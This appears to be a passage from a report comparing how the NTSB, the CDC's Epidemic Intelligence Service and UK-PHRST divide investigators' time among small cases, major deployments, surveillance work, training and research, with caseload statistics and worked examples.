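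Working with parties also changes when the stakes are higher. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, the NTSB and its parties formed more than 18 groups. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reported that Boeing told investigators it had no studies on a theory that heat from the air conditioning had made vapour in the fuel tank explosive. It did have one, but took three years to acknowledge and release it. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its civil and military divisions. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB group leader, told Salon that party members delayed or shaded information "all the time". An engine maker helping to investigate a training plane crash also has an interest in the outcome, but seldom has as much money at risk, so an investigator who has handled dozens of those cases may still be too trusting in a major one.

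### Who gets the practice

The investigators who handle the most small cases usually do not lead the large ones. A regional investigator typically works alone on accidents involving private, training, charter or crop-spraying flights. The investigator-in-charge of an airline accident comes from a separate headquarters division, and the group chairmen from other headquarters divisions that specialise in engines and structures, flight operations, weather, human performance or survival.

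Regional investigators often help with major cases, and they can ask headquarters specialists for help with their own. A powerplant engineer might work on an airliner's engine one day and advise on a flight school's fuel pump the next. The laboratories are the most fully shared part of the agency, because the same metallurgist examines cracks from ships, trains and aircraft of every size. A light aircraft's broken crankshaft gives the metallurgist much the same practice as an airliner's fan blade.

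Those arrangements keep technical skills in use, but headquarters staff also need practice running a team, and they get some of it from medium-sized cases. The annual report lists 19 significant aviation investigations open at the end of 2025, and nine of them involved no deaths. Those nine include runway near-collisions, a bird strike and a hard landing. Such an investigation can involve several specialists, an airline and a manufacturer, but it brings fewer reporters and grieving families, so a new investigator-in-charge's mistakes do less harm.

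Foreign accidents give headquarters specialists more work of this kind. Under an international agreement, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the country that built or registered the aircraft can send a representative. The NTSB received 1,104 foreign notifications in 2025 and assisted in 479 investigations, but its aviation investigators travelled for only three. This work gives specialists plenty of practice at reading evidence remotely and reviewing other people's drafts, but very little at accident sites.

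The NTSB's highway office works in almost the opposite way because the law lets it choose its cases. It had the equivalent of 33 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, and in calendar year 2025 it made 16 launches and issued seven reports. Its standard team for a major crash has an investigator-in-charge and five specialists, so highway staff practise teamwork on a large share of their cases but see far fewer causes. No one seems to have compared the two offices' performance, though that would be the nearest thing to a test of whether many solo cases or a few team cases prepare investigators better.

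### When a major case arrives

An investigator can easily pause a small case after collecting the evidence that won't last. By then the wreckage is in storage, the laboratory has the part it will examine, and the file will be just as clear in a month. Before that, the case can't wait, because rain washes away marks on the ground and witnesses talk to each other. An investigator who leaves for an airline crash can usually set aside most of a caseload, but a colleague has to cover any accident that has just happened.

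The NTSB has many open cases for its investigators to work on in quiet weeks and drop in an emergency. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the average NTSB investigation took 22 months in 2020, up from 19 months in 2016. Government Executive (2023), reporting on that audit, added that the agency had the same number of staff as 20 years before. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of open cases equals the number arriving per year multiplied by the average time each one takes, in years. At 1,300 cases a year and 22 months each, the NTSB would have about 2,400 open at once, or more than 40 for each regional investigator.

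This arrangement was tested on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The NTSB issued urgent safety recommendations on 7 March, 37 days later. It held a three-day, 33-hour hearing that summer and met to decide the cause on 27 January 2026, just under a year after the crash.

Six of the other 18 significant investigations on the year-end list began between the collision and 12 April, including those into fatal crashes in Philadelphia, Nome and Jersey City. The next accident on the list, the crash of a cargo jet in Louisville, was in November. The accidents were unrelated, so the bunching may be only chance, but the investigations needed many of the same specialists and laboratories in the same eleven weeks.

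The agency's published totals show no sign that small cases suffered. It produced 1,436 reports in 2025, 18% more than in 2024, while staff numbers fell. That was perhaps a hundred more than the number of new domestic cases, so the backlog shrank. However, the 2024 total works out at about 1,220, which suggests that the backlog had grown by a similar amount that year. Over the two years, the agency roughly kept pace with new cases.

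These figures can't show whether the collision delayed other work. Most reports published in 2025 covered accidents from earlier years, so slower work on the 2025 accidents would show up in 2026 or 2027. A delay might also be too small to see in the totals. As a hypothetical example, if the collision took ten regional investigators off their caseloads for two weeks each, and each usually finished one report every two weeks, it would postpone ten of 1,350 reports, or less than 1%.

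The office's report counts are consistent with a delay that it later made up. It issued 1,188 reports from October 2024 to September 2025 and 1,357 in calendar year 2025. Both periods include January through September 2025, so the office must have issued about 170 more reports in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024. Investigators may have been clearing files that had waited since the spring, but a change in how the office approves or counts reports could equally explain the increase.

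Ten of the 19 open investigations were more than a year old, and eight of those ten involved no deaths. The NTSB planned to finish the reports on a 2023 bird strike and a 2023 hard landing in February 2026, 26 and 29 months after the events. Both were already more than a year old when the collision happened, so it can't be the only reason they took so long, but the collision's 12 months shows that less urgent work waits. The mid-sized cases that train team leaders seem to wait longest, because they need several specialists at once and a major case takes those same people.

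### Overwork and missed training

In the late 1990s, after TWA 800 and other airline crashes, the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned the think tank RAND to study how the agency worked. Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, gave Congress early findings in May 1999. As Salon reported them, NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and 40% of the most experienced employees said they were doing no training. RAND's survey also rated the agency's pay as uncompetitive. The final report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that poor control of information and a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations.

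RAND's survey is the best evidence against relying on small cases alone. The staff it surveyed had a steady supply of them, more than 2,000 air accidents a year by Salon's count, and the most experienced were still falling behind. An unlimited caseload takes up time that people would otherwise spend on skills the cases don't exercise, and courses are easier to postpone than a case with a family waiting for an answer.

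Lebow also told Congress to expect fewer major accidents but more complex ones, because modern aircraft link their systems electronically and a fault in one can cause trouble in another. Small cases prepare investigators less well for such faults. Many light aircraft still have a cable running from the pedals to the rudder, and an investigator can see whether it has snapped, but a fault that passes through several computers may leave no visible trace. As small and major cases grew less alike, an investigator could practice constantly on older designs and still have a lot to learn at the next airline crash.

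Hall accepted that the agency was short of people and blamed the White House budget office. Flight International reported that he accused the office of risking "the safety of the American people" by ignoring requests for more investigators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002), the record of a July 1999 hearing, shows that the agency asked for 100 more employees than Congress had authorised. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, a former vice chairman of the NTSB, praised its work but pressed Hall to say which of the extra resources mattered most. RAND blamed part of the problem on the agency itself. According to Flight International, RAND's study described the agency as "insular" for making too little use of experts in other agencies and universities.

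The 52-hour figure is more than 25 years old and comes from an unusually busy time. The NTSB sent out 31 duty crews in 1998, whereas a Board member seems to have gone to only 11 accidents in 2025. The aviation office then had 130 people for more than 2,000 accidents, or about 15 each. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff and issued 1,357 reports, or 11 to 12 each. The caseload per person has probably fallen by about a quarter, so the overwork may have eased. It is less certain whether training has improved. The agency opened its own training centre in 2003, but GAO found in 2023 that it still lacked comprehensive information on its staff's skills.

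### What the aviation duty costs

The NTSB must investigate every aviation accident, so budget cutters can't cancel its small cases, but the agency also can't turn down the ones that teach it nothing. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) found that the agency had investigated nearly 2,000 aviation accidents in 2005 and only 47 in all other kinds of transport combined. GAO objected that this duty leaves fewer staff for accidents outside aviation that may matter more for safety. Senator Ernest Hollings had similarly complained at the 1999 hearing that the Board spent most of its resources on the safest form of transport.

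Counting cases overstates the imbalance, since one person can handle most aviation accidents and a bridge collapse needs a large team. Spending is a better measure. In the 2025 fiscal year the aviation office cost $39.7 million, about 55% of what the NTSB spent on its four investigating offices, but it produced 94% of the reports. That is about $29,000 per report for aviation and about $420,000 for the other three offices. Both figures leave out the laboratories and management, and they mix fiscal-year costs with calendar-year reports. Even so, small aviation cases look cheap individually, but the 1,350 of them together take up a good part of the office's year.

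GAO recommended that the NTSB adopt risk-based criteria for choosing which accidents to investigate and make more use of safety studies, since it had done only four in six years. The NTSB agreed. The criteria could help only with rail, pipeline and other cases where the agency has a choice, because the law still requires it to investigate every aviation accident. No one could tell how much staff time the aviation investigations were taking, because the NTSB had no accounting system that recorded the full cost of each investigation.

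The agency can, however, decide how much effort each case gets, and it saves mainly on travel. *Fly By*, an investigation by the Arnolt Center, Indiana University's centre for investigative journalism, puts the average at three aviation accidents or incidents a day, or about 1,100 a year. The 166 aviation launches of 2025 equal 15% of that total, or 12% of the 1,357 aviation reports issued that year. *Fly By* raises a concern about independence, because when nobody from the NTSB goes, the agency depends on others to collect the evidence, and some of them have a stake in the findings. In 1999 Hall answered a similar complaint about the party system by arguing that outsiders only help to gather facts, while the NTSB alone analyses them. That defence is weaker when the outsiders are the only people who saw the wreckage at the site.

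Investigators also lose practice when they don't travel to accident sites. If regional investigators made all 166 aviation launches, each would get about three a year. At that rate, an investigator would have a 47% chance of going three months without visiting a site. Investigators who close a case every two weeks may be very good at records, interviews and writing but rather out of practice at reading a crash site. The NTSB could fix this without any new cases by considering who has waited longest, as well as the merits of the accident, when it chooses some trips.

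### When the work stops

A partial shutdown of the federal government closed most of the NTSB for 35 days, from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019. During that time, the agency did not send investigators to 22 accidents it would normally have visited. That rate equals about 230 missed launches a year, close to the 242 launches the agency made in 2025, so the shutdown seems to have stopped nearly all ordinary visits to accident scenes.

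Investigators could still open those 22 cases late and work from stored wreckage, maintenance records and photographs that police or FAA inspectors had taken. But they could no longer see the site as it was, and we can't tell from the number of missed launches how many final reports were less certain as a result. Comparing those 22 reports with similar cases from the months before would give some idea of how much a site visit helps.

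Desk work stopped too, but investigators can catch up on it later. At 2025's rate of about 28 reports a week, a five-week halt would delay about 140 reports, slightly more than the agency seems to have cut from its backlog in all of 2025. Research on retention suggests that most skills fade little in five weeks, so the halt harmed the cases more than the investigators' skills. A manager who wants to free a month for training can pause report writing and still send someone to each new scene that merits a visit.

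## Surveillance and supervised service: how EIS officers spend their two years

Under federal law, the NTSB has a steady supply of small cases, but the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) must wait to be invited. Health authorities request Epi-Aids too rarely to keep every officer in the field, so the CDC places each officer for two years with a public health team that has year-round work, much of it surveillance.

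### From the summer course to the placement

Host teams and incoming officers pair up at the programme's spring conference, and the two-year term starts in July, usually in a new city. The first month is a course that, according to the CDC's *What Fellows Do*, covers investigating outbreaks, analysing data, evaluating surveillance systems, explaining risks to the public and working with state and local health departments. First-year officers have another week of classes in October, on writing, presenting and talking to journalists. Second-year officers have a week in August on leadership and scientific writing. Everyone attends the spring conference and monthly seminars and training sessions.

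The CDC says that about 10% of the training is classroom teaching, exercises and e-learning, and about 90% is work under a supervisor, usually a former officer. The courses and two four-day conferences take about eight weeks, or 8% of the two years, and the monthly sessions could easily make up the rest of the 10%.

The CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that the programme had 95 officers in July 2025. Of these, 53 worked at the CDC, 27 at state or territorial health departments, 14 with cities, counties, tribes and other partners, and one in a joint post. An officer at headquarters belongs to a team that covers one subject, such as respiratory infections, and works beside national specialists in it. An officer in a state health department works on a wider mix of subjects, because the state has to deal with whatever its doctors and laboratories report.

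All officers, wherever they work, must take part in a field investigation, analyse epidemiological data, evaluate a surveillance system, speak to scientific audiences and the public, and write abstracts, short public health bulletins and a journal manuscript. As part of this work, Elizabeth Garcia, an officer in the class of 2024, wore a tick costume at the Pennsylvania Farm Show to draw visitors to an exhibit on Lyme disease.

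EIS officers meet routinely with their supervisors, so they get regular comments on real work. The experienced child-abuse interviewers in Lamb's study lost this feedback when their supervision ended.

### How many Epi-Aids an officer joins

For an Epi-Aid, the CDC sends a team with at least one officer from outside the area. A specialist at headquarters supervises the team, but the local authority stays in charge. An Epi-Aid lasts one to three weeks, generally on site, according to the CDC's *Requesting an Epi-Aid* (2026). The team then writes a report for the agency that requested the Epi-Aid.

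*Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best count of Epi-Aids per officer. Between 2005 and 2014 there were 807 Epi-Aids, on which 698 officers made 1,522 trips, or 2.2 each. That average leaves out officers who never went. Classes then had about 80 members, so about 160 officers were serving at any time, and they averaged 0.95 trips a year, or 1.9 over a two-year term.

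This is almost the same as the one major case a year that each crew in the invented AI team could expect. If officers were chosen at random, about 15% would finish without an Epi-Aid. The published totals are consistent with that. About 960 people would have served at some point in those ten years, a few of them for only six months of the period, and random selection would have put about 76% of them on at least one Epi-Aid, compared with an actual share of about 73%.

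Two Epi-Aids of one to three weeks each take up at most 6% of a two-year term. Classroom training takes about ten weeks. That leaves roughly 90 weeks, including holidays, for the placement.

Large emergencies take many officers from their placements at once. In 2009, 72 officers, almost half of the programme, worked on Epi-Aids for the influenza pandemic, and 46 worked on eight Epi-Aids for Ebola in 2014. An analysis or a manuscript can wait while its author is in West Africa, but a state health department that relies on its officer to investigate local outbreaks has to find somebody else to do it.

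Formal Epi-Aids are only part of officers' fieldwork. An officer placed with the state of Minnesota, for example, can investigate an outbreak of illness at a restaurant there without a request to the CDC. Coronado and colleagues put the number of such investigations at 600 to 800 a year, but that includes work by other CDC staff in states and abroad. The CDC's fact sheet *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025) gives a total of more than 300 investigations a year, or two to three per officer. It also lists 135 officers as having supported local emergency response in fiscal year 2024. The whole programme had 135 officers in July 2024, so this figure may count every officer, not just those who responded.

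Epi-Aids may have become much rarer. The CDC's 2025 update describes four from that fiscal year, including a measles outbreak in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, and guests' possible exposure to rabies from bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park. Their serial numbers run from 2 to 11. If the CDC numbers Epi-Aids in order and these four are spread over the year, the total was far below the average of 81 a year in 2005–14. But the four are only a sample, and later Epi-Aids that year could have higher numbers.

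### Evaluating a surveillance system

A surveillance system is the chain of people and records through which a health department learns of a disease. A doctor suspects an infection and orders a test, a laboratory finds it positive, somebody sends a report, and a clerk or a computer adds it to a database. Cases can be lost at every step. Evaluators measure how many are lost and judge whether the remaining data are good enough for the decisions that depend on them.

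The CDC published guidelines for these evaluations in 1988 and revised them in 2001. The evaluator first talks to the people who supply and use the data, then describes the system step by step, gathers evidence on how well it performs, and recommends changes. The guidelines list nine qualities to judge. An officer can calculate two of them as proportions, sensitivity (the share of real cases that the system detects) and positive predictive value (the share of reported cases that are real). Timeliness is the delay between illness and action, and representativeness is whether the reported cases resemble the missed ones in characteristics such as age and place. The others are data quality, simplicity, flexibility, stability, and acceptability (people's willingness to take part).

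After Hurricane Fiona hit Puerto Rico in 2022, EIS officer Forrest Jones reviewed the island's surveillance system for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people often catch from water contaminated with animal urine.

Suppose an island's health department received 120 reports of leptospirosis last year. The officer checks each one against laboratory results and finds that 90 are real cases. The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%.

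Missed cases are harder to count because nobody reported them. The officer searches the hospitals' records for the same year and finds 100 confirmed cases, only 40 of which are among the reports, so the system missed at least 60. The two sources together contain 150 different patients, so sensitivity can't be higher than 90 ÷ 150, or 60%.

The true figure is lower, since some patients are in neither source. If patients in the hospital records are just as likely as other patients to have been reported, the system catches 40% of all cases, the same share as of hospital cases. The island then had 90 ÷ 0.4 = 225 cases, 75 of them in neither source. Epidemiologists call this the capture-recapture method. EIS officers used it in 1994 to study school-related deaths, according to *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Thacker, Stroup and Sencer, 2011). The 40% estimate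 is probably too high, because very sick patients are more likely both to reach a hospital and to be reported.

The officer then considers whether the island should also accept reports of suspected cases, without waiting for a positive test. A trial of the wider rule on last year's records gives these results:

| | Present rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the year | 120 | 300 |
| Real cases among them | 90 | 135 |
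| False alarms | 30 | 165 |
| Estimated cases on the island | 225 | 225 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 45% |

The wider rule finds 45 more cases but also produces 135 more false alarms. If staff need three hours to rule out each one, that is about 400 extra hours of work a year. The officer might recommend keeping the present rule in ordinary months and switching to the wider one after a flood, when missing the start of an outbreak would do more harm.

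An officer who leaves on an Epi-Aid halfway through an evaluation like this can return to the list of hospital cases a month later, because the records will still be there.

### The data and the people who hold it

Suppose a hurricane floods the same island a year later, and 12 reports arrive in a week instead of the usual two or three. An officer who had done the evaluation would multiply by 0.75 to remove false alarms, divide by 0.4 to allow for missed cases, and start from an estimate of about 22 cases, while someone who had read only the reports would assume 12. The officer would also know that this estimate could be wrong, because doctors who expect leptospirosis after a flood test more people, which raises sensitivity, and a laboratory without electricity reports no cases.

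Investigators often use surveillance data. Thacker and colleagues read the reports of all 4,484 Epi-Aids from 1946 to 2005 and found that 435 of the 846 from the last decade of that period (51%) either began with a review of surveillance data or used the data in the analysis. Officers also evaluate or build surveillance systems during emergencies. In 2010, six went to Haiti for the cholera epidemic, where their tasks included evaluating surveillance.

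An evaluation also introduces the officer to people whose help they will need on the first day of an outbreak, because it involves asking laboratory managers, hospital nurses and database staff how they work. These relationships matter a great deal to the CDC, which depends on states to invite it and to share their records. In the programme's first years some states did neither. New York, then the most populous state, requested no Epi-Aid between 1946 and 1955. Its health officer, Herman Hilleboe, reportedly said, referring to the EIS's founder, Alexander Langmuir, "I don't want any of Langmuir's storm troopers in New York." Every state has since asked for help, and Thacker and colleagues attribute some of the earlier reluctance to a belief that officers did not respect local needs.

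An EIS officer already working in a health department doesn't need an invitation to investigate an outbreak there. For example, an officer assigned to the state health department led the investigation that traced the parasite cryptosporidium to Milwaukee's water supply, after it had made more than 400,000 people ill, and the investigation was not an Epi-Aid.

Nobody seems to have tested whether evaluating surveillance systems makes officers better at investigating outbreaks. All officers have to do an evaluation, so there is no comparison group. The argument for the requirement is strong for outbreaks that officers trace through reports, but weaker for cases such as an unexplained illness on one hospital ward, where the first useful evidence may be a nurse's recollection.

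### Two years as a staffing choice

The NTSB can keep an investigator for decades, while the EIS replaces half its officers every July. Just before a class graduates, its members have two years' experience each and the class below has one, so if the classes are the same size, the programme loses two-thirds of its officers' experience in a single month. The new class then spends July on its course, which leaves only the officers with one year's experience available for field work.

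In return, the CDC gets people who have recently left universities and hospitals and know current methods. Thacker and colleagues found that 65% of the Epi-Aid reports from 1956 to 1965 contained no statistical results, compared with only 3% of those from 1996 to 2005. They suggest that the growing mix of professions among officers helped. In the 1950s a statistician in the programme introduced a new way of measuring how income and status affect risk, and the programme's first anthropologist applied anthropological methods to polio in Arizona. Computers also got cheaper and epidemiology as a whole became more statistical, so permanent staff might have improved nearly as much. Still, a regular intake is an obvious way to keep methods from becoming outdated, as long as the recruits' own knowledge is current.

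Fixed terms also limit skill decay. Officers learn to investigate outbreaks in July and leave the programme two years later. In between, each works on about two Epi-Aids and several smaller investigations, so they seldom go long without some practice.

EIS officers stay for only two years, so their supervisors are the main people who remember earlier investigations. Written records also help, and the CDC's library kept bound copies of Epi-Aid reports going back to 1946. In 1965 officers investigated pneumonia at a hospital in Washington, DC, and in 1967 an outbreak of fever at a Michigan health department, where the air conditioning also made the investigators ill. They found no cause for either. After an Epi-Aid in Pennsylvania in 1976, the CDC's laboratory identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease and found that it had also caused both of these outbreaks and a third from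 1957. By then, nearly all the officers who investigated the earlier outbreaks would have left the programme.

Supervision takes a lot of senior staff time, and a planner who copied only the two-year terms would leave out most of the resources required. If each officer needs half a day a week from a senior colleague, which is a guess, 95 officers would take up the equivalent of nine or ten full-time posts. Those colleagues have to be good investigators and stay in their jobs. In an AI team, they would also have to keep learning as fast as their recruits.

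### Graduates' careers and Epi-Aid publications

Many former officers go on to run the agencies that hold the data. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist and colleagues, 2022) found that 185 of 353 people (52%) who had held any of five kinds of senior post were alumni. Among state epidemiologists, who direct disease investigation in each state, 61 of 175 (35%) were alumni. In the CDC's 2025 count, alumni made up 44% of state public health veterinarians. A serving officer who phones a state for help therefore has a good chance of reaching a former officer.

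These figures show where alumni end up, but not how much the programme contributed. The CDC picks about one applicant in seven, mostly people with doctorates who already want to work in public health, and many of them would have done well without the programme. Comparing officers with applicants who narrowly missed selection would give a better idea of its effect. The CDC should have the names, since it turned down about 290 people for the class of 2025 alone.

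The share of recent graduates who stay in public health is also high but seems to have fallen. The CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* put it at 97%, the 2025 update at 90%, and the programme's web page at about 88% in August 2026. The CDC doesn't define "recent", so the periods may overlap. A fall would not be surprising, because the federal government had been dismissing new graduates. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reported that many of the probationary staff the CDC lost in early 2025 had come straight from fellowships like this one.

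Coronado and colleagues found that 394 of the 807 Epi-Aids (49%) had led to at least one publication by June 2015. There were 280 journal articles and 131 reports in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR), the CDC's bulletin. The median article had 11 citations, and a tenth of the articles had none. The most cited article, on deaths from prescription drug overdoses, had 450.

Publication was slow, especially in journals. The median MMWR report came out 196 days after the Epi-Aid began, fast enough to warn other states about a continuing hazard. The median journal article took 828 days, so even an officer who left on an Epi-Aid on the first day of the two-year term would typically have graduated before the article came out. Officers were first authors of 86% of these articles, and many must have finished them while working in their next job. This may be one reason why half of the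 Epi-Aids led to no publication, although each still produced a report for the agency that had requested it.

Citations measure how useful an investigation was to researchers, but they are a poor guide to whether it stopped an outbreak. Thacker and colleagues give examples of practical results. After officers linked deaths in Alaska to three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles in 1983, testimony to the federal consumer safety regulator led to a national ban. A series of investigations in 1988–89 led to the recall of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement. These are successes selected from thousands of cases. Measuring the value of an Epi-Aid would require comparing outbreaks that the CDC attended with similar ones that it didn't, which is difficult because states are most likely to ask for help with the worst outbreaks.

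Most of this evidence comes from the CDC. Four CDC employees wrote the 2016 count, most of So's colleagues worked at the agency, and Sencer had retired from it. The counts of trips and publications are probably sound, because anyone can check the publications. The judgements that Epi-Aids are effective deserve more caution, because they come from the agency that asks Congress to fund Epi-Aids.

### Smaller classes and the cuts of 2025–26

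The programme is now about half the size it was in 2023, when it had 172 officers. It chose 86 people for each of the classes of 2022 and 2023, 50 for 2024, 47 for 2025 and 40 for 2026. If all 40 took up their places in July 2026, about 87 officers are serving now. The steepest drop came before the Trump administration took office, so the later cuts can't explain it. There was no shortage of candidates either, since 316 people applied for the class of 2024 and 306 for the class before.

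The administration then nearly ended much of what was left. Meador's *Q&A* for the American Public Health Association describes how officers learned in February 2025 that they would lose their jobs, and how the government reversed the decision after an outcry. That spring a federal hiring freeze threatened the incoming class, without which the programme would have halved when the older class graduated. The health department granted an exemption weeks before the 30 June start date, after the new officers had matched with their placements.

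The third threat came on 10 October 2025, during a government shutdown, when more than 1,300 CDC employees received dismissal notices. *Hundreds of CDC 'disease detectives' fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs* (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025) reported that about 700 of the notices were withdrawn over the weekend, including those of EIS officers, and that a federal official blamed a system glitch. Food Safety Magazine reported that 70 officers were dismissed and rehired, which would be about three-quarters of the programme. Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025) reported that the staff of the MMWR also got their jobs back. The CDC's injury centre, however, lost 132 people. It had hosted six EIS officers from the class of 2022 and had one from the class of 2025.

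Fixed terms made the programme easier to shrink. A team whose members serve for two years loses half its people in a one-year hiring freeze and all of them in a two-year freeze. The NTSB, which has permanent staff, lost only about 7% of its people in a year when federal employment fell.

Placements have changed along with the numbers:

| Class | Officers | With health departments and local partners |
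|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 27 (31%) |
| 2023 | 86 | 31 (36%) |
| 2024 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| 2025 | 47 | 26 (55%) |

The 2024 row counts the officers still serving in July 2025. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the number of officers at the CDC fell from 88 to 53, and the number elsewhere fell from 47 to 42. A likely reason is that cuts to the CDC's own programmes left fewer teams able to take an officer. As a result, a larger share of officers have daily contact with local data and outbreaks, but fewer work beside national specialists.

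The range of subjects officers work on at headquarters has narrowed too. Of the 21 officers in the class of 2025 who went to the CDC, 16 joined its two main centres for infectious disease. Neither class serving in July 2025 had anyone at the National Center for Environmental Health, which took two officers from each of the classes of 2022 and 2023. *Examples of applied public health*, a review of that centre and its sister agency for toxic substances, counted 110 Epi-Aids by their officers between 2006 and 2015, a third of them on toxic chemicals. An officer can still go to a chemical spill, but is now less likely to have spent the previous year on such work.

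The loss of senior staff may do more lasting damage, because they supervise the officers and know the programme's history. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* found that the CDC's workforce was 26.7% smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024, but that figure covers all staff and doesn't show how many supervisors left. The supply of future supervisors is shrinking as well. A class of 86 would add about 83 people a year to public health if 97% stayed in the field, while a class of 40 would add 36 if 90% stayed.

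Replacements have been slow to arrive. ABC News reported in October that the CDC was behind other health agencies in rebuilding its staff (*CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*, 2026). A week later, Heckman (2026) wrote in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* that the agency's leaders had nearly finished a hiring plan, although employees had been hearing similar messages since March. The EIS is still recruiting, and applications for the class of 2027 closed in June.

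## Studies and research between deployments

EIS officers usually write up one outbreak at a time, while the NTSB's safety studies and UK-PHRST's research often draw on many events. The NTSB has a separate division for its studies, but UK-PHRST expects the people it sends to outbreaks to do research between deployments.

### What a study can show that a case can't

A crash investigator sometimes learns that a pilot who died had taken a sedating antihistamine, which is found in many allergy pills and sleep aids. The investigator can consider whether it slowed that pilot's reactions, but one case doesn't show how many pilots fly after taking it or how much it raises their risk. Suppose 10% of pilots fly after taking the drug, and it doubles their chance of a fatal crash. It would then turn up in about 18% of the pilots who die (0.2 ÷ 1.1), but investigators couldn't tell from their own files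 that this was higher than the rate among all pilots.

In 2014 the NTSB published a study of whether pilots were using more drugs that could impair them. The researchers needed no new tests, because a federal laboratory routinely tests samples from pilots who die in crashes. They took the results for 6,677 pilots who died between 1990 and 2012, sorted the drugs into categories such as potentially impairing, controlled and illegal, and tracked each category over time. The share of these pilots with any drug in their bodies rose from about 10% to about 40%. Many of those drugs were harmless in a cockpit, and pilots were also getting older, but the share with potentially impairing drugs rose too. The most common of these was diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine.

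The study had no figures for pilots who hadn't crashed, so it couldn't show that the drugs had made crashes more likely. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA measure drug use among living pilots and compare the two groups. It also asked the FAA to teach pilots which common medicines impair them and to publish a clear policy on marijuana. It asked the states to have doctors discuss with their patients how medicines affect driving and flying.

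In a 2020 update covering pilots who died between 2013 and 2017, 28% had taken a potentially impairing drug, up from 23% in the previous five years. Judging the risk requires the rate among all pilots, which is missing. If 28% of all pilots take such drugs, those pilots are no more likely than others to die in a crash, but if only 16% do, they are about twice as likely. In 2025 the NTSB completed further research on the toxicology of fatally injured pilots. Investigators collect the data in their ordinary cases, so researchers can return to the subject every few years.

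Industry representatives told GAO in 2006 that they wanted more safety studies, because studies let the NTSB analyse trends and prevent accidents instead of waiting for them.

### Who does the NTSB's studies

The NTSB did four studies in six years and told GAO that the number was "resource driven". The agency's 2025 report lists one completed safety research product and 204 data analyses. The NTSB may not define a research product exactly as GAO defined a study, but full studies still seem to be rare.

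The NTSB's Safety Research Division employs researchers, data analysts and statisticians, and is in the same office as the laboratories. In 2025 it supported 36 accident investigations, answered 155 requests (about three a week) for data or research help from within the agency, and published the annual statistics on civil aviation accidents. The NTSB doesn't publish how many hours each kind of work took, but a long study that nobody is waiting for is easy to postpone when a colleague needs an answer within days, so even people hired to do studies may have trouble finding time for them.

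Some of the division's short analyses serve as studies within a single investigation. After the Potomac collision, its staff searched safety reports and aircraft position records for earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters in the area. These records could show how often other aircraft had come close to colliding, which investigators could not learn from the wreckage.

Because the division does this work, crash investigators spend little of their own time on safety studies. One drawback is that investigators are often the first to notice that the same part keeps breaking, and a study would give them a reason to look back across their closed files. Some look back anyway. In 2025 Erik Mueller, an engineer at the agency, published a review of NTSB investigations in which a hydraulic part on the Cessna 210, a light aircraft, had failed from metal fatigue. The same year the railway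 office drew on several investigations for each of two safety alerts, which are short public warnings. One was about workers stepping onto track near unsecured equipment, and the other was about conductors riding on railcars that a locomotive is pushing.

On balance, separating researchers from responders seems sensible for the NTSB. Its regional investigators already have more interruptible casework than they can finish, and few of them are trained to analyse 23 years of test results. Researchers who are not on a duty crew can also keep working when the crew deploys. A team with few small cases has less reason to do this, because it would be paying one group to do studies while its responders had too little to do.

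### How UK-PHRST divides its members' time

UK-PHRST combines research with response because of what went wrong in the West African Ebola epidemic. By the time most trials of treatments and tests began, too few patients were left to give a clear result. *An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* (2021), a case study of the team's first two years, quotes someone who helped design the team. This person said that Ebola's death rate fell from 70–80% to about 50% during the epidemic and nobody knew why, because responders hadn't collected enough data.

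The case study draws on internal documents, observation of meetings, and 19 interviews from 2017–18 with the team's founders, managers, members, funders and outside partners. It describes a core team of about a dozen people, including three epidemiologists, two microbiologists, two clinical researchers, a social scientist, a logistician and specialists in data and infection control. Managers expected each member to work as a responder, a researcher and a trainer, both during and between deployments.

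Requests for the team's help mostly come from governments or through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the World Health Organization coordinates. British ministers have to approve each deployment, and members should then leave within 48 hours. They typically stay four to six weeks.

UK-PHRST doesn't seem to publish how its members divide their hours, but the team hired the consultancy Itad to evaluate its first phase, and the resulting report gives enough figures to estimate their time in the field. *Mid-point evaluation of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (UK-PHRST)* (Saville, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) reports 13 deployments and 1,491 person-days in the field between April 2017 and June 2019. If twelve core members had shared those days equally, each would have been away for about 55 days a year, or 15% of the time.

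The days were not shared equally among specialities. Epidemiology and surveillance took 651 of them, which would be about 96 days a year for each of the three epidemiologists and about 41 for each of the other nine members. Reservists and trainees did some of this work, so the actual figures are lower, but the difference is probably real. Saville and colleagues found that partners often asked for epidemiologists, data scientists, clinicians and infection-control specialists, and seldom for the social scientist or the logistician.

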